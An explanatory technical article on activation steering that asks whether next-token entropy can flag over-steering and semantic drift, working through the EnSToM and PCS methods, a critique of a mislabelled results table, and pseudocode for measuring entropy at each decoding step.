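# Next-token entropy as a test for over-steering and semantic drift in language models

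## Steering, next-token distributions and entropy

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model generates text, a program adds a fixed vector to the numbers inside one of its layers, which moves the text toward a trait such as a happier tone or simpler words. A small vector may have no noticeable effect, while a large one ruins the text. Researchers would like to detect this damage automatically while the model is still generating. One candidate signal is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the tokens that could come next.

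### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first replaces each token of the text so far with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds two updates to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Because each block adds to the vector instead of replacing it, researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and write h for its value at a given layer.

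After the last block the model rescales the vector to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one raw score per token. The scores are the logits, y₁ to y_V for a vocabulary of V tokens, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

The probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. A sampling rule picks a token from it, the program appends that token to the text, and the computation runs again. Under softmax, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to every other token's by e (about 2.7), so a modest change inside the model can make a large change at the output.

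### Adding a steering vector

At one chosen layer, steering replaces h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. The model's weights stay as they were.

The usual recipe for v is a difference of means. Someone collects texts that show the trait and texts that lack it, runs both sets through the model, records the residual stream at the chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other:

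v = (mean of h over texts with the trait) − (mean of h over texts without it)

What the two sets share should cancel, and what remains should point toward the trait. This assumes that the model represents the trait as a direction, a widely held view called the linear representation hypothesis. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) used 500 generated responses for each set. For the set without the trait, it tried both responses showing the opposite trait and responses to an empty prompt. Much less data can be enough. An early version of the method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took its vector from a single pair of prompts. In an experiment on steering toward weddings, nearly all the tokens whose probability rose most were wedding words (the exceptions were "OG" and "08").

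The added vector reaches the output by two routes. Part of it rides along the residual stream to the end, where it raises the logits of tokens whose rows in the unembedding matrix point the same way as v. The later blocks also respond to the altered stream, and their response is harder to predict. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as

y(α) = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

with LN for the normalisation, W for the unembedding matrix and R(α) for everything that the later blocks do differently because of the push.

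### Too little and too much

Choosing a steering strength is mostly a matter of trial and error. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models toward 150 concepts at many strengths and used an LLM judge (a language model that scores outputs) to label 1.4 million answers. An answer is under-steered if the concept is missing, successful if it shows the concept and addresses the prompt coherently, and over-steered if it no longer addresses the prompt coherently. In one case, they asked what machine learning is and steered toward emojis. The table is modelled on that case, with invented wording.

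| Strength | Answer to "What is machine learning?" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Machine learning is a way for computers to learn from data. | Under-steered |
| Useful | Machine learning 🤖 is a way for computers to learn from data 📊 | Success |
| Excessive | 🤖🤖🤖🤖🤖🤖🤖🤖🤖🤖🤖🤖 | Over-steered |

As α increased, under-steering became steadily less common and over-steering more common, while the success rate rose and then fell. Some concepts had a wide useful range of α, but for others a small increase took the answers from under-steered to over-steered. Across all values of α, difference-of-means vectors succeeded only 16 to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

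Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured this decline in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They steered summaries toward simpler language and asked an LLM judge to rate the results from 0 to 1. At strength 1, simplicity rose from 0.80 to 0.92, while fluency fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. At strength 2, fluency dropped to 0.45 and simplicity also began to fall. At strength 5, fluency was 0.27 and simplicity was 0.53, so the summaries were less simple than they were without steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar finding from earlier work, that large strengths visibly degraded open-ended text, while strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, by only a couple of percentage points.

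None of these numbers applies directly to another experiment. The push is α times v, and the length of v depends on the model, the layer and the method, so an α of 5 can ruin the output in one paper and barely affect it in another. Fan and colleagues needed an α roughly twenty times larger on two of their three models when they took v from a linear classifier instead of a difference of means.

### Over-steering and semantic drift

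Over-steering is steering so strong that the text loses coherence, relevance or task competence. Gibberish is the obvious case, but competence can suffer even when the steering hits its target. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that edits several features of a model's activations at once, on MMLU questions. On Llama-8B it moved the answers toward the requested styles. Accuracy meanwhile fell from 64% to 46%, and a judge's coherence score from 4.57 to 2.24 out of 5. (The study used the strengths that Auto Steer selected, so it leaves open whether a gentler edit would have kept the accuracy.)

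Semantic drift is movement of the text's content away from the prompt or topic, and it can happen without steering. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) measures how far a text's content shifts between its beginning and its end, and found high drift over about a hundred tokens for every generation method it compared. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) defines drift broadly, as divergence from the subject of the prompt with a growing loss of relevance, coherence or truthfulness, and studies it in biographies written by Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Some of the biographies fell into loops, while others stayed fluent to the end. A reader who did not know the facts would see nothing wrong with one about the actor Matthew Perry. It began with his role in *Friends* and his family, then placed him at a university where he had only intended to enrol and in a fraternity, a detail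 whose wording matches his father's Wikipedia page.

Strong steering can also produce this fluent kind of drift. In an example from *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a model steered at α = +5 produced a bleak pattern of negations ("you have long since stopped...") instead of answering the question. Braun and colleagues found that as they raised the steering strength, models first invented facts that suited the trait and only later began repeating words. One article described social media criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights through Ukrainian airspace. The unsteered summary reported the criticism, but when steered toward positive sentiment at strength 1.5, a model with about a billion parameters wrote that the airline had won praise for reassuring its passengers.

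To see how common such inventions were, Braun and colleagues had people check 25 summaries per setting for contradictions of the source. For the same small model, they found 4 contradictions without steering, 10 when steering toward negative sentiment and 9 toward positive, both at strength 1.5. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the counts were 1, 3 and 4. The samples are small, but contradictions increased with steering in both models. Over-steering and semantic drift thus overlap, but a model can drift without being steered, and an over-steered model can stay on topic while repeating itself endlessly.

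### Entropy and its relatives

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced entropy as a measure of information. For a next-token distribution it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that maximum is about 11.5 nats.

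A toy vocabulary of five tokens can show how the measure behaves. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and we steer the model toward weddings. The first column of numbers gives the unsteered distribution. The other three give invented results of steering, in which probability spreads evenly, moves to the wedding words, or concentrates on one of them.

| | Unsteered | Flattened | Shifted | Collapsed |
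|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| sofa | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| floor | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| cake | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| altar | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.16 | 1.61 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| Branching factor | 3.18 | 5.00 | 3.18 | 1.25 |
| KL divergence from unsteered (nats) | 0 | 0.47 | 1.57 | 2.73 |
| Cross-entropy, unsteered as reference (nats) | 1.16 | 1.61 | 2.73 | 4.38 |

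The unsteered entropy is 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.20 × 1.61 + 0.10 × 2.30 + 0.05 × 3.00 + 0.05 × 3.00, or 1.16 nats, where the second number in each product is −log p. The shifted distribution has the same entropy, because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on which tokens they belong to. Producing this shift does not require a large intervention, since the logit of "altar" has to rise by only about 5 relative to the logit of "mat".

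Entropy in nats is hard to picture, so it often helps to convert it to the branching factor, exp(H), which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. Here it is 3.18 without steering and 5 when the distribution is flat. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) applies the idea to whole answers. It treats the texts a model might plausibly write as a tree, and calculates how many branches per step a perfectly regular tree of the same size would have.

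Entropy also gives a lower bound on the probability of the most likely token, p₁. Entropy H is an average of −log p, and the most likely token has the smallest −log p, so H ≥ −log p₁ and therefore p₁ ≥ exp(−H). *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) includes this result as a lemma. In the collapsed column, the bound is 0.80 and p₁ is 0.96. Low entropy therefore guarantees that one token is dominant, but that token may not be a sensible continuation.

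Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions token by token. For a steered distribution Q and an unsteered one P it is

D(Q‖P) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

For the shifted column, the five terms are −0.12, −0.07, 0, 0.28 and 1.49, which add up to 1.57. KL divergence detects the move from "mat" to "altar", which entropy does not. It is also asymmetric. Between the unsteered and flat distributions, it is 0.47 when the flat one is Q and 0.45 when the unsteered one is Q. Computing it requires both distributions, which in practice means running the model again without steering.

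Cross-entropy measures how well one distribution predicts outcomes that come from another. With P as the source of the text and Q as the predictor,

H(P, Q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The last row of the table uses the unsteered distribution as the true distribution P. The cross-entropy of the shifted distribution is then 0.60 × 3.00 + 0.20 × 3.00 + 0.10 × 2.30 + 0.05 × 1.61 + 0.05 × 0.51, or 2.73 nats. For real text P is unknown, so researchers run the model on existing documents and average −log q over the tokens that actually come next. If the next token is "mat", −log q is 0.51 nats for the unsteered model and 3.00 for the shifted one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy this way on a million tokens of web text. Steering in either direction raised it, roughly in proportion to α² for small α. Unlike entropy, cross-entropy requires a reference text, which is not available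 when a model generates a new answer.

### The proposal

One proposed sign of over-steering is a flat, high-entropy next-token distribution after an intervention. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) write in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* that high entropy suggests steering has spread the probability over many unlikely tokens, which often signals semantic drift or over-steering. The model already computes the whole distribution at every step, so calculating its entropy takes almost no extra compute. An operator could monitor the entropy during generation, without running a second model to judge the finished answer.

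## Where the claim that high entropy means over-steering comes from

The claim that high entropy signals over-steering comes from a short appendix passage in which Becker and colleagues define the measurements for their method, Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering (PCS). They cite no experiment for the claim, but they credit the use of entropy to an earlier method, EnSToM (Entropy-scaled Steering vectors for Topic Maintenance). Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used entropy in *EnSToM* to choose a steering strength before steering began. They did not test whether entropy reveals over-steering.

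### How EnSToM sets the steering strength

Suh and colleagues designed EnSToM for chatbots that should stick to one task. In one scenario, a bank customer is ordering personal checks. The bot should help if the customer asks how to add a checkbook cover, but decline and return to the order if the customer asks which banks are the largest in the world. An off-topic question like this is called a distractor in the dataset.

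With written instructions alone, Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, refused only 28% of distractors. Steering it toward refusal at a fixed strength raised this to 80%, but the model also began to refuse on-topic questions, and the share of these it answered fell from 94% to 70%. The researchers therefore wanted to steer strongly on distractors and weakly on everything else, which required a way to tell them apart.

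Their steering vector comes from 100 examples in ten banking scenarios. Each example is a multiple-choice prompt with a distractor and two possible replies, one that refuses and one that engages. They ran each prompt twice, ending it once with the letter of the refusal and once with the letter of the engaging reply, and subtracted the activations at one layer. They then rescaled the differences to the same length and averaged them.

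When a new question arrives, the method works as follows.

1. The model reads its instructions, the conversation so far and the question, and generates two tokens without steering, choosing the most probable token each time.
2. During this step, the program computes an entropy at layer 16 or layer 19 of the model's 32 layers and averages it over the two tokens.
3. A formula converts the average into a steering strength.
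4. The model generates its answer with the steering vector, multiplied by that strength, added at one layer between 13 and 16.

The formula is

C = C_max / (1 + exp(−αδ(H − t)))

where C is the steering strength and H the entropy. (In this formula α is the steepness of the curve, not the steering strength.) The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that runs from zero to the maximum strength C_max. At the threshold t, the strength is half the maximum. Suh and colleagues set C_max to 1.5, α to 5 and t to 7.5.

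The remaining symbol, δ, is either +1 or −1 and determines whether high or low entropy leads to strong steering. The researchers chose it by comparing the average entropies of distractors and on-topic questions. Distractors had lower entropy at layer 16, so δ is −1 there, and higher entropy at layer 19, where δ is +1.

| Entropy H | Strength if read at layer 16 | Strength if read at layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
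| 7.0 | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8.0 | 0.11 | 1.39 |

Layer 16 gave the better results, and there the model gets stronger steering when entropy is low. (A later method, *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), steers harder as entropy rises.)

EnSToM reads an intermediate layer over two tokens and computes one steering strength for the whole answer. It takes the reading before it adds the vector, so the reading cannot reflect any damage that the vector does. Becker and colleagues instead write that EnSToM monitors the output distribution at each decoding step, and when they compare running times, they attribute part of its delay to a per-token entropy calculation.

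In one of EnSToM's results, at layer 19, high entropy goes with off-topic user questions. This result doesn't show whether the model's answers drift after steering.

### How well the method worked

Suh and colleagues tested EnSToM on 550 distractors and 550 on-topic questions from the banking scenarios. GPT-4o classified each reply as a refusal or an appropriate answer. The table shows the share of distractors the tested model refused, the share of on-topic questions it answered, and the average of the two.

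| Method | Distractors refused | On-topic questions answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Fixed strength, steering at layer 15 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fixed strength, steering at layer 16 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Entropy from layer 16, steering at layer 15 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Entropy from layer 16, steering at layer 16 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Entropy from layer 19, steering at layer 16 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

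With steering at layer 16, the best version lost 9 percentage points in refusals but regained nearly 20 points in on-topic answers. Some of that gain may have come from weaker steering overall. The fixed version applied the maximum strength of 1.5 to every question, whereas EnSToM applied less to many questions, whether or not entropy had classified them correctly. A fixed strength of about 1 would have been a useful comparison.

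Entropy separated the two types of question to some extent. In the researchers' counts, 82.5% of distractors received a strength of at least 1.0, compared with 40.2% of on-topic questions. By the formula, a strength of 1.0 or more at layer 16 means an entropy of at most 7.36. A rule with that entropy as its cutoff would therefore have flagged 82.5% of the distractors, but also 40.2% of the on-topic questions.

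Suh and colleagues describe the on-topic questions that received strong steering as "oversteered". They mean that the steering was stronger than the question called for and risked a needless refusal, not that the text became incoherent. The model still answered 79% of these questions acceptably. If anything, over-steering in this sense went with low entropy at layer 16, but only because the formula assigned stronger steering to questions with low entropy there.

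The results depended a good deal on the threshold, t. At t = 2 or 4, nearly every question had an entropy above it, so the model received almost no steering and refused only about 30% of distractors. At t = 9, nearly every question fell below it, and the results were close to those of fixed steering. The best averages came at t = 7.5 and 8. The choice of examples used to build the steering vector mattered less. Vectors built from questions about education, health or insurance also worked on the banking questions, as did one built from only ten banking examples.

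For a second model, Ministral-8B, the researchers read entropy at layer 28 and used a threshold of 3.0. With steering at layer 18, refusals of distractors rose from 25% to 63%, while answers to on-topic questions fell from 98% to 91%. The method carried over to this model with a different layer and threshold, and Suh and colleagues list having to choose both by hand as a limitation. They also acknowledge that the entropies of the two types of question overlap, so the method does the opposite of what they intended for some questions.

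Their only example of text breaking down under strong steering is in the appendix. A customer setting up a trust account asked about the history of the Federal Reserve. At strength 1 the model politely declined, at strength 3 it kept repeating the word "initials", and at strength 5 it produced only line breaks. The researchers used the example to show why the maximum strength needs care, and reported no entropies for it. It would also be a poor example of a flat distribution, because this kind of repetition is usually very predictable. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that repetitive steered text was highly predictable to an external language model even though its quality was poor.

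### What entropy means inside the model

Computing an entropy at layer 16 requires the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at that layer by the unembedding matrix and skips the remaining 16 layers. This produces a valid probability distribution, but the model never samples from it.

The two kinds of entropy differ greatly in size. EnSToM's threshold of 7.5, if measured in nats, corresponds to a branching factor of about 1,800 tokens, and even its "low" example of 7.0 corresponds to about 1,100. Becker and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.65 for steered Llama-2-7B, which corresponds to about two tokens. Entropy measured at the final output would almost never exceed EnSToM's threshold.

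(EnSToM's description also leaves some doubt about the scale. Suh and colleagues write that the first of the two tokens usually has an entropy near zero. An average of 7.5 would then require 15 at the second token, but the maximum for Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is 10.4 nats, or just under 15 bits. Perhaps the remark applies to the final layer and not to layer 16. Anyone who wants to reuse the threshold should recompute it.)

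Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, measured next-token entropy at each layer of Llama-2. They used prompts with one obvious next word, such as a list of French words with Chinese translations that left out the last translation. Through the first half of the layers, entropy was about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform distribution. Around the middle it dropped sharply, as the English version of the right word began to gain probability. It then stayed low, with a small rebound when probability moved from the English word to the Chinese one.

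On these prompts, the early distributions were nearly flat during normal operation. High entropy at an intermediate layer can mean only that the distribution has not yet concentrated on one word. EnSToM's layers 16 and 19 are also close to the drop, where a difference of a few layers could change the measured entropy a lot. This may partly explain why the order of distractors and on-topic questions reverses between the two layers, though neither study tested this.

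Suh and colleagues offer another explanation, based on attention. They suggest that at layer 16 a distractor draws attention to its few unusual words, which raises the logits of fewer tokens and lowers the entropy. In their account, attention spreads to other words a few layers later and the entropy rises. They found the same reversal in every domain they examined, so it is unlikely to be specific to the banking questions. However, they inferred the role of attention from earlier research and did not manipulate attention to see whether entropy changed.

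Intermediate distributions can also misrepresent the model's final prediction. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) averaged the logit-lens probabilities for each token over many positions and compared them with the averages at the last layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. The same comparison between the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family gave only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the logit lens often gave the highest probability to the token the model had just read.

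Much of this error arises because layers store information in different ways, while the unembedding matrix fits only the last layer. Belrose and colleagues trained a small correction for each layer, called the tuned lens, which greatly reduced the bias. Their figure for GPT-Neo does not carry over to Llama-2, but it is a reason to treat uncorrected entropy as a feature for classification rather than a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word. EnSToM can still use this entropy if it differs reliably between distractors and on-topic questions.

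It is less clear whether the difference is reliable across models. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) plotted entropy by layer for 12 models and found that the shape of the curve depended more on model family than on size. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually. In Llama models, it started low, rose and stayed high for many layers, then fell only near the end. The Llama pattern differs from what Wendler and colleagues saw in Llama-2, possibly because Ali and colleagues mostly started from a blank prompt, which allows many continuations. They also found that the shape changed with the task and the format of the text.

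Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *What Intermediate Layers Know*. They tried to distinguish ordinary prompts from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They computed entropy at eight layers for each token of the prompt, in one model each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Average entropy, the measure closest to what EnSToM uses, separated the two kinds of prompt only weakly. The trend in entropy from the beginning of the prompt to the end worked better, especially at intermediate layers. But during jailbreaks entropy fell in Llama and Qwen and rose in Gemma, so they had to determine the direction separately for each model, much as Suh and colleagues had to choose δ for each layer.

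Nikolenko and colleagues found that the signal weakened at the last layer, which supports EnSToM's use of the model's internal layers to classify requests. Their results are not evidence that the entropy of the final distribution can detect over-steering, because they did not steer any of the models and measured entropy on prompts rather than generated text.

### The entropy figures in PCS

If EnSToM does not establish the claim, Becker and colleagues' own work still could. Their method chooses a steering strength based on the cosine similarity between the steering vector and a vector for the concept in the prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The program draws candidate strengths from a bell curve centred on 3.0 plus 2.5 times the similarity. At a similarity of 0.4, the centre is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 0.4. At 0,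 the centre is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 1.0, so the program searches more widely. It then checks how much each candidate changes the difference between the logits of two possible answers.

Becker and colleagues use entropy only after this choice, to judge whether the output remains stable. Their main comparison on this point is a small appendix table with two baselines, which they call "L-Steer". The baseline figures exactly match the accuracies that Suh and colleagues published for EnSToM.

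| Steering layer | "Steering score" in PCS | "Focus/Entropy" in PCS | Distractors refused in EnSToM | On-topic questions answered in EnSToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.810 | 0.747 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| 16 | 0.709 | 0.895 | 0.709 | 0.895 |

The baseline "entropies" are therefore the shares of on-topic banking questions that the model answered, and the baseline "steering scores" are the shares of distractors that it refused. In the PCS table, "On-topic" even appears beside the two supposed entropies. The name "L-Steer" probably comes from two neighbouring column headings in EnSToM's table, "L" and "Steer @".

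Becker and colleagues compare these figures with a steering score of 1.034 and an entropy of 0.733 for PCS. Both PCS numbers also appear in their main results, as the scores for one of 15 concepts, a set of questions on whether a model accepts changes to its goals. They are therefore comparing an entropy of 0.733 from one task with an accuracy of 0.747 from another. They conclude that PCS matches "established entropy stability metrics", but the closeness of these two numbers is not evidence about entropy. The mix-up also obscures which results are better, because higher accuracy is better but they read higher entropy as worse, so 0.895 would beat 0.747 as an accuracy and lose to it as an entropy.

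The paper also plots an "entropy gap" across the layers of Llama-2-7B, with curves for the original activations, EnSToM and PCS. Becker and colleagues report that PCS flattens the curve between layers 13 and 15 and take this as a sign of more stable steering. The gap is again measured inside the model. The plot does not show whether answers with a larger gap were also less coherent, which one would need to know to connect the gap with over-steering.

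Becker and colleagues did observe over-steering. Ordinary strengths had little effect on about a quarter of their prompts. At a strength of 8, the logits nearly always moved as intended, but the answers were often incoherent or off topic. Their evidence of this drift is a sentiment score that fell as strength increased, and they report no entropies for these answers. In a separate experiment on one concept, they varied a setting of the method, and the best strength ranged from 3.04 to 4.20. A judge's rating of the text stayed between 3.67 and 3.87 out of 5, with no steady decline, so this range was probably too narrow to show over-steering. They reported no entropy for this experiment either.

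### A test across fifteen concepts

The main results of PCS do contain real entropies. Becker and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B toward 15 concepts, among them seeking power, seeking wealth and preferring immediate rewards. They report the average entropy and average steering score for each concept, based on 50 random samples and eight repetitions. The steering score combines concept presence, instruction following and fluency.

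These figures allow a rough test. Over-steered text should score lower on fluency and on following instructions, so if high entropy usually indicated over-steering, entropy and steering scores should be negatively correlated across concepts. The correlations below are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Average entropy | Lowest and highest entropy | Correlation of entropy with steering score |
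|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.27 to 1.04 | +0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.42 | +0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.23 | −0.21 |

On Llama-2-7B, concepts with higher entropy had slightly better scores, with a correlation of +0.30, which is the opposite of the prediction. But with only 15 concepts, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to +0.70. It also depends heavily on one concept, the preference for immediate rewards, which had the lowest entropy and the lowest score. Without that concept, the correlation falls to +0.10. The correlations for Qwen and Gemma are also weak, and they differ in sign.

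The main problem is that the data compare different concepts rather than different strengths of steering, which a much larger sample would not solve. Questions about one concept may allow more varied wording than questions about another, in which case entropy would differ even without steering. Without an unsteered baseline, this difference cannot be separated from the effect of the vector. PCS is also designed to choose a suitable strength for each concept, so few of the answers may be over-steered. Even a strong negative correlation would have been hard to interpret, because difficult concepts might have both uncertain answers and low scores.

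The differences between models are much clearer than the correlations. Each of Gemma's 15 average entropies is more than twice as high as any of Qwen's. If the entropies are in nats, the typical branching factor is 2.7 for Gemma and 1.2 for Qwen. A threshold of 0.6 would flag every concept on Gemma and none on Qwen, yet Gemma had the higher average steering score, 1.15 compared with 1.02.

Which concepts have high entropy also differs between models. The preference for immediate rewards, which had the lowest entropy of all 15 concepts on Llama, had the highest on both Qwen and Gemma. A raw entropy value is therefore hard to interpret without an unsteered baseline from the same model on the same prompts.

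## Measuring entropy at each decoding step

To test whether over-steering flattens the next-token distribution, we can compare the entropy of a model's final output at each decoding step with and without steering. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but it requires several choices, some of which can hide the flattening.

### The calculation

At each step the program converts the logits y to log-probabilities, computes the entropy and stores it with the step number and the chosen token.

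```
for t = 1, 2, 3, ... until the text ends:
    y     = next-token logits of the steered model, as 32-bit numbers
    m     = max(y)
    logp  = (y - m) - log(sum(exp(y - m)))
    H     = -sum(exp(logp) * logp)            # in nats
    token = sample(y, temperature, top_p)
    store t, token, H, exp(max(logp))
    append token to the text
```

The lines for m and logp are a numerically stable log-softmax. Softmax takes the exponential of every logit, and in 32-bit arithmetic this overflows once a logit passes about 88. Subtracting the largest logit first prevents the overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(−m) cancels. Working with log p throughout avoids another error. A program that computes p first and takes the logarithm afterwards may round a tiny probability to zero, and zero times minus infinity gives "not a number", which ruins the whole sum. (Some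 samplers set the logits of excluded tokens to minus infinity. If the program uses those logits, it must leave the excluded tokens out of the sum.)

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that H is a property of the distribution, not of the token sampled from it. The same word can be drawn from a near-certain distribution in one sentence and a spread-out one in the next. When H is measured on finished text, the logits at position i predict the token at position i + 1, so a program that pairs them with the token at i assigns every entropy to the wrong token.

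Measuring entropy adds negligible computation to each decoding step. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 14 billion per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Calculating the entropy takes around five operations per vocabulary entry, or 160,000 for Llama-2's 32,000-token vocabulary. *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (Bhattacharjee, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) checks the entropy at every step and reruns some of the model's layers where it is high. The paper's formula for computation includes the rerun layers, which add at most 5% of a forward pass in its example, but omits the entropy check.

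### Before or after the sampler changes the distribution

Most samplers alter the distribution before drawing from it. Temperature divides all logits by a number T, which sharpens the distribution when T is below 1. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. Sharpening and truncation both lower the entropy. The unsteered distribution for "The cat sat on the" had an entropy of 1.16 nats. A temperature of 0.5 lowers this to 0.50, and a top-p of 0.9 alone lowers it to 0.85.

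For a study of over-steering, the better default is to measure entropy before applying the sampling settings. That entropy describes the model's own distribution, so it stays comparable when someone changes the settings, and it includes the unlikely tokens that Becker and colleagues' claim is about. Entropy measured after applying the settings describes the probabilities the sampler draws from, which is what matters for the text a user gets.

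*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OpenAI API and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically compute log-probabilities from the unscaled logits whatever the sampling temperature. Wang and colleagues include the temperature in their definition of entropy, but they generated their text at T = 1, where scaled and unscaled logits give the same entropy.

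Temperature still affects entropy computed from unscaled logits, because it changes which words end up in the text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web texts at several temperatures. Over the continuation, entropy stayed roughly level at T = 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature. The steered and unsteered runs therefore need the same sampling settings.

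### The whole vocabulary or the likeliest tokens

Anyone who steers a model has access to its activations, and so to all of its logits. Some researchers still use only the N likeliest tokens, out of habit or because their API returns no more than that (20 for OpenAI's, when Moslonka and colleagues wrote). This loses little for ordinary text generated without steering. On 180,000 tokens from an unsteered Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, Moslonka and colleagues found that the median probability outside the ten likeliest tokens was below 0.0001. When steering flattens the distribution, it moves probability out of the top few tokens, so keeping only those tokens loses more.

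Suppose a vocabulary has 50,001 tokens. One token has a probability of 90%, and the other 50,000 share the remaining 10% evenly, so each has 0.000002. The entropy is

0.90 × 0.105 + 0.10 × 13.12 = 0.095 + 1.312 = 1.41 nats

A distribution in which four tokens have 25% each has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39 nats. All four tokens may be good continuations. In the 90% case, one draw in ten produces an effectively random token, so a 20-token text drawn this way has an 88% chance of containing at least one.

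| Measurement | One token at 90%, 50,000 sharing 10% | Four tokens at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, whole vocabulary | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| Entropy, 20 likeliest, not rescaled | 0.095 | 1.39 |
| Entropy, 20 likeliest, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.0006 | 1.39 |
| Entropy after top-p at 0.9 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Full entropy can't distinguish the two cases. *Entropy-informed Decoding* gives a lower bound on the most likely token's probability, but that bound is nearly the same for both, at 0.24 and 0.25. The actual probabilities are 0.90 and 0.25, so the pseudocode stores the highest probability at each step to tell the cases apart.

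Truncating to the top 20 tokens has a worse effect. It keeps only 19 of the 50,000 unlikely tokens, so the entropy drops from 1.41 to almost nothing, and a monitor would rate the distribution as very confident. Rescaling also caps the entropy at log 20, or 3.0 nats, however flat the full distribution becomes.

The top K probabilities alone are enough to set limits on the missing entropy. Let Q be the total probability of the tokens outside the top K, and p_K the smallest probability in the top K. No missing token can have a probability above p_K, so the missing entropy is at least −Q log p_K. It is largest when the missing tokens share Q equally, which gives an upper limit of −Q log(Q / (V − K)). In the 90% case both limits are 1.31 nats, and adding this to 0.095 gives the full 1.41. Moslonka and colleagues use the upper limit with 50 in place of V, because their sampler only drew from the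 50 most likely tokens. Here that would give 0.57 nats, less than half of the missing entropy.

### Units and summaries

The base of the logarithm only changes the unit, and one nat is 1.44 bits. In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain their threshold of 1 nat as a branching factor of about 2.7.

Dividing H by log V gives a number between 0 and 1, but does little to make models with different vocabularies comparable, because log V changes so slowly with V. In Becker and colleagues' results, Gemma's average entropy was 4.8 times Qwen's. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Qwen's about 152,000, so the division only reduces the ratio to 4.6.

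How entropy is summarised across many steps matters more. Wang and colleagues computed the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics. About half of the entropies were below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. With a distribution this skewed, few steps have an entropy close to the mean. A mean of 0.3 could come from mild uncertainty at every step or from a few steps with very high entropy among hundreds with almost none.

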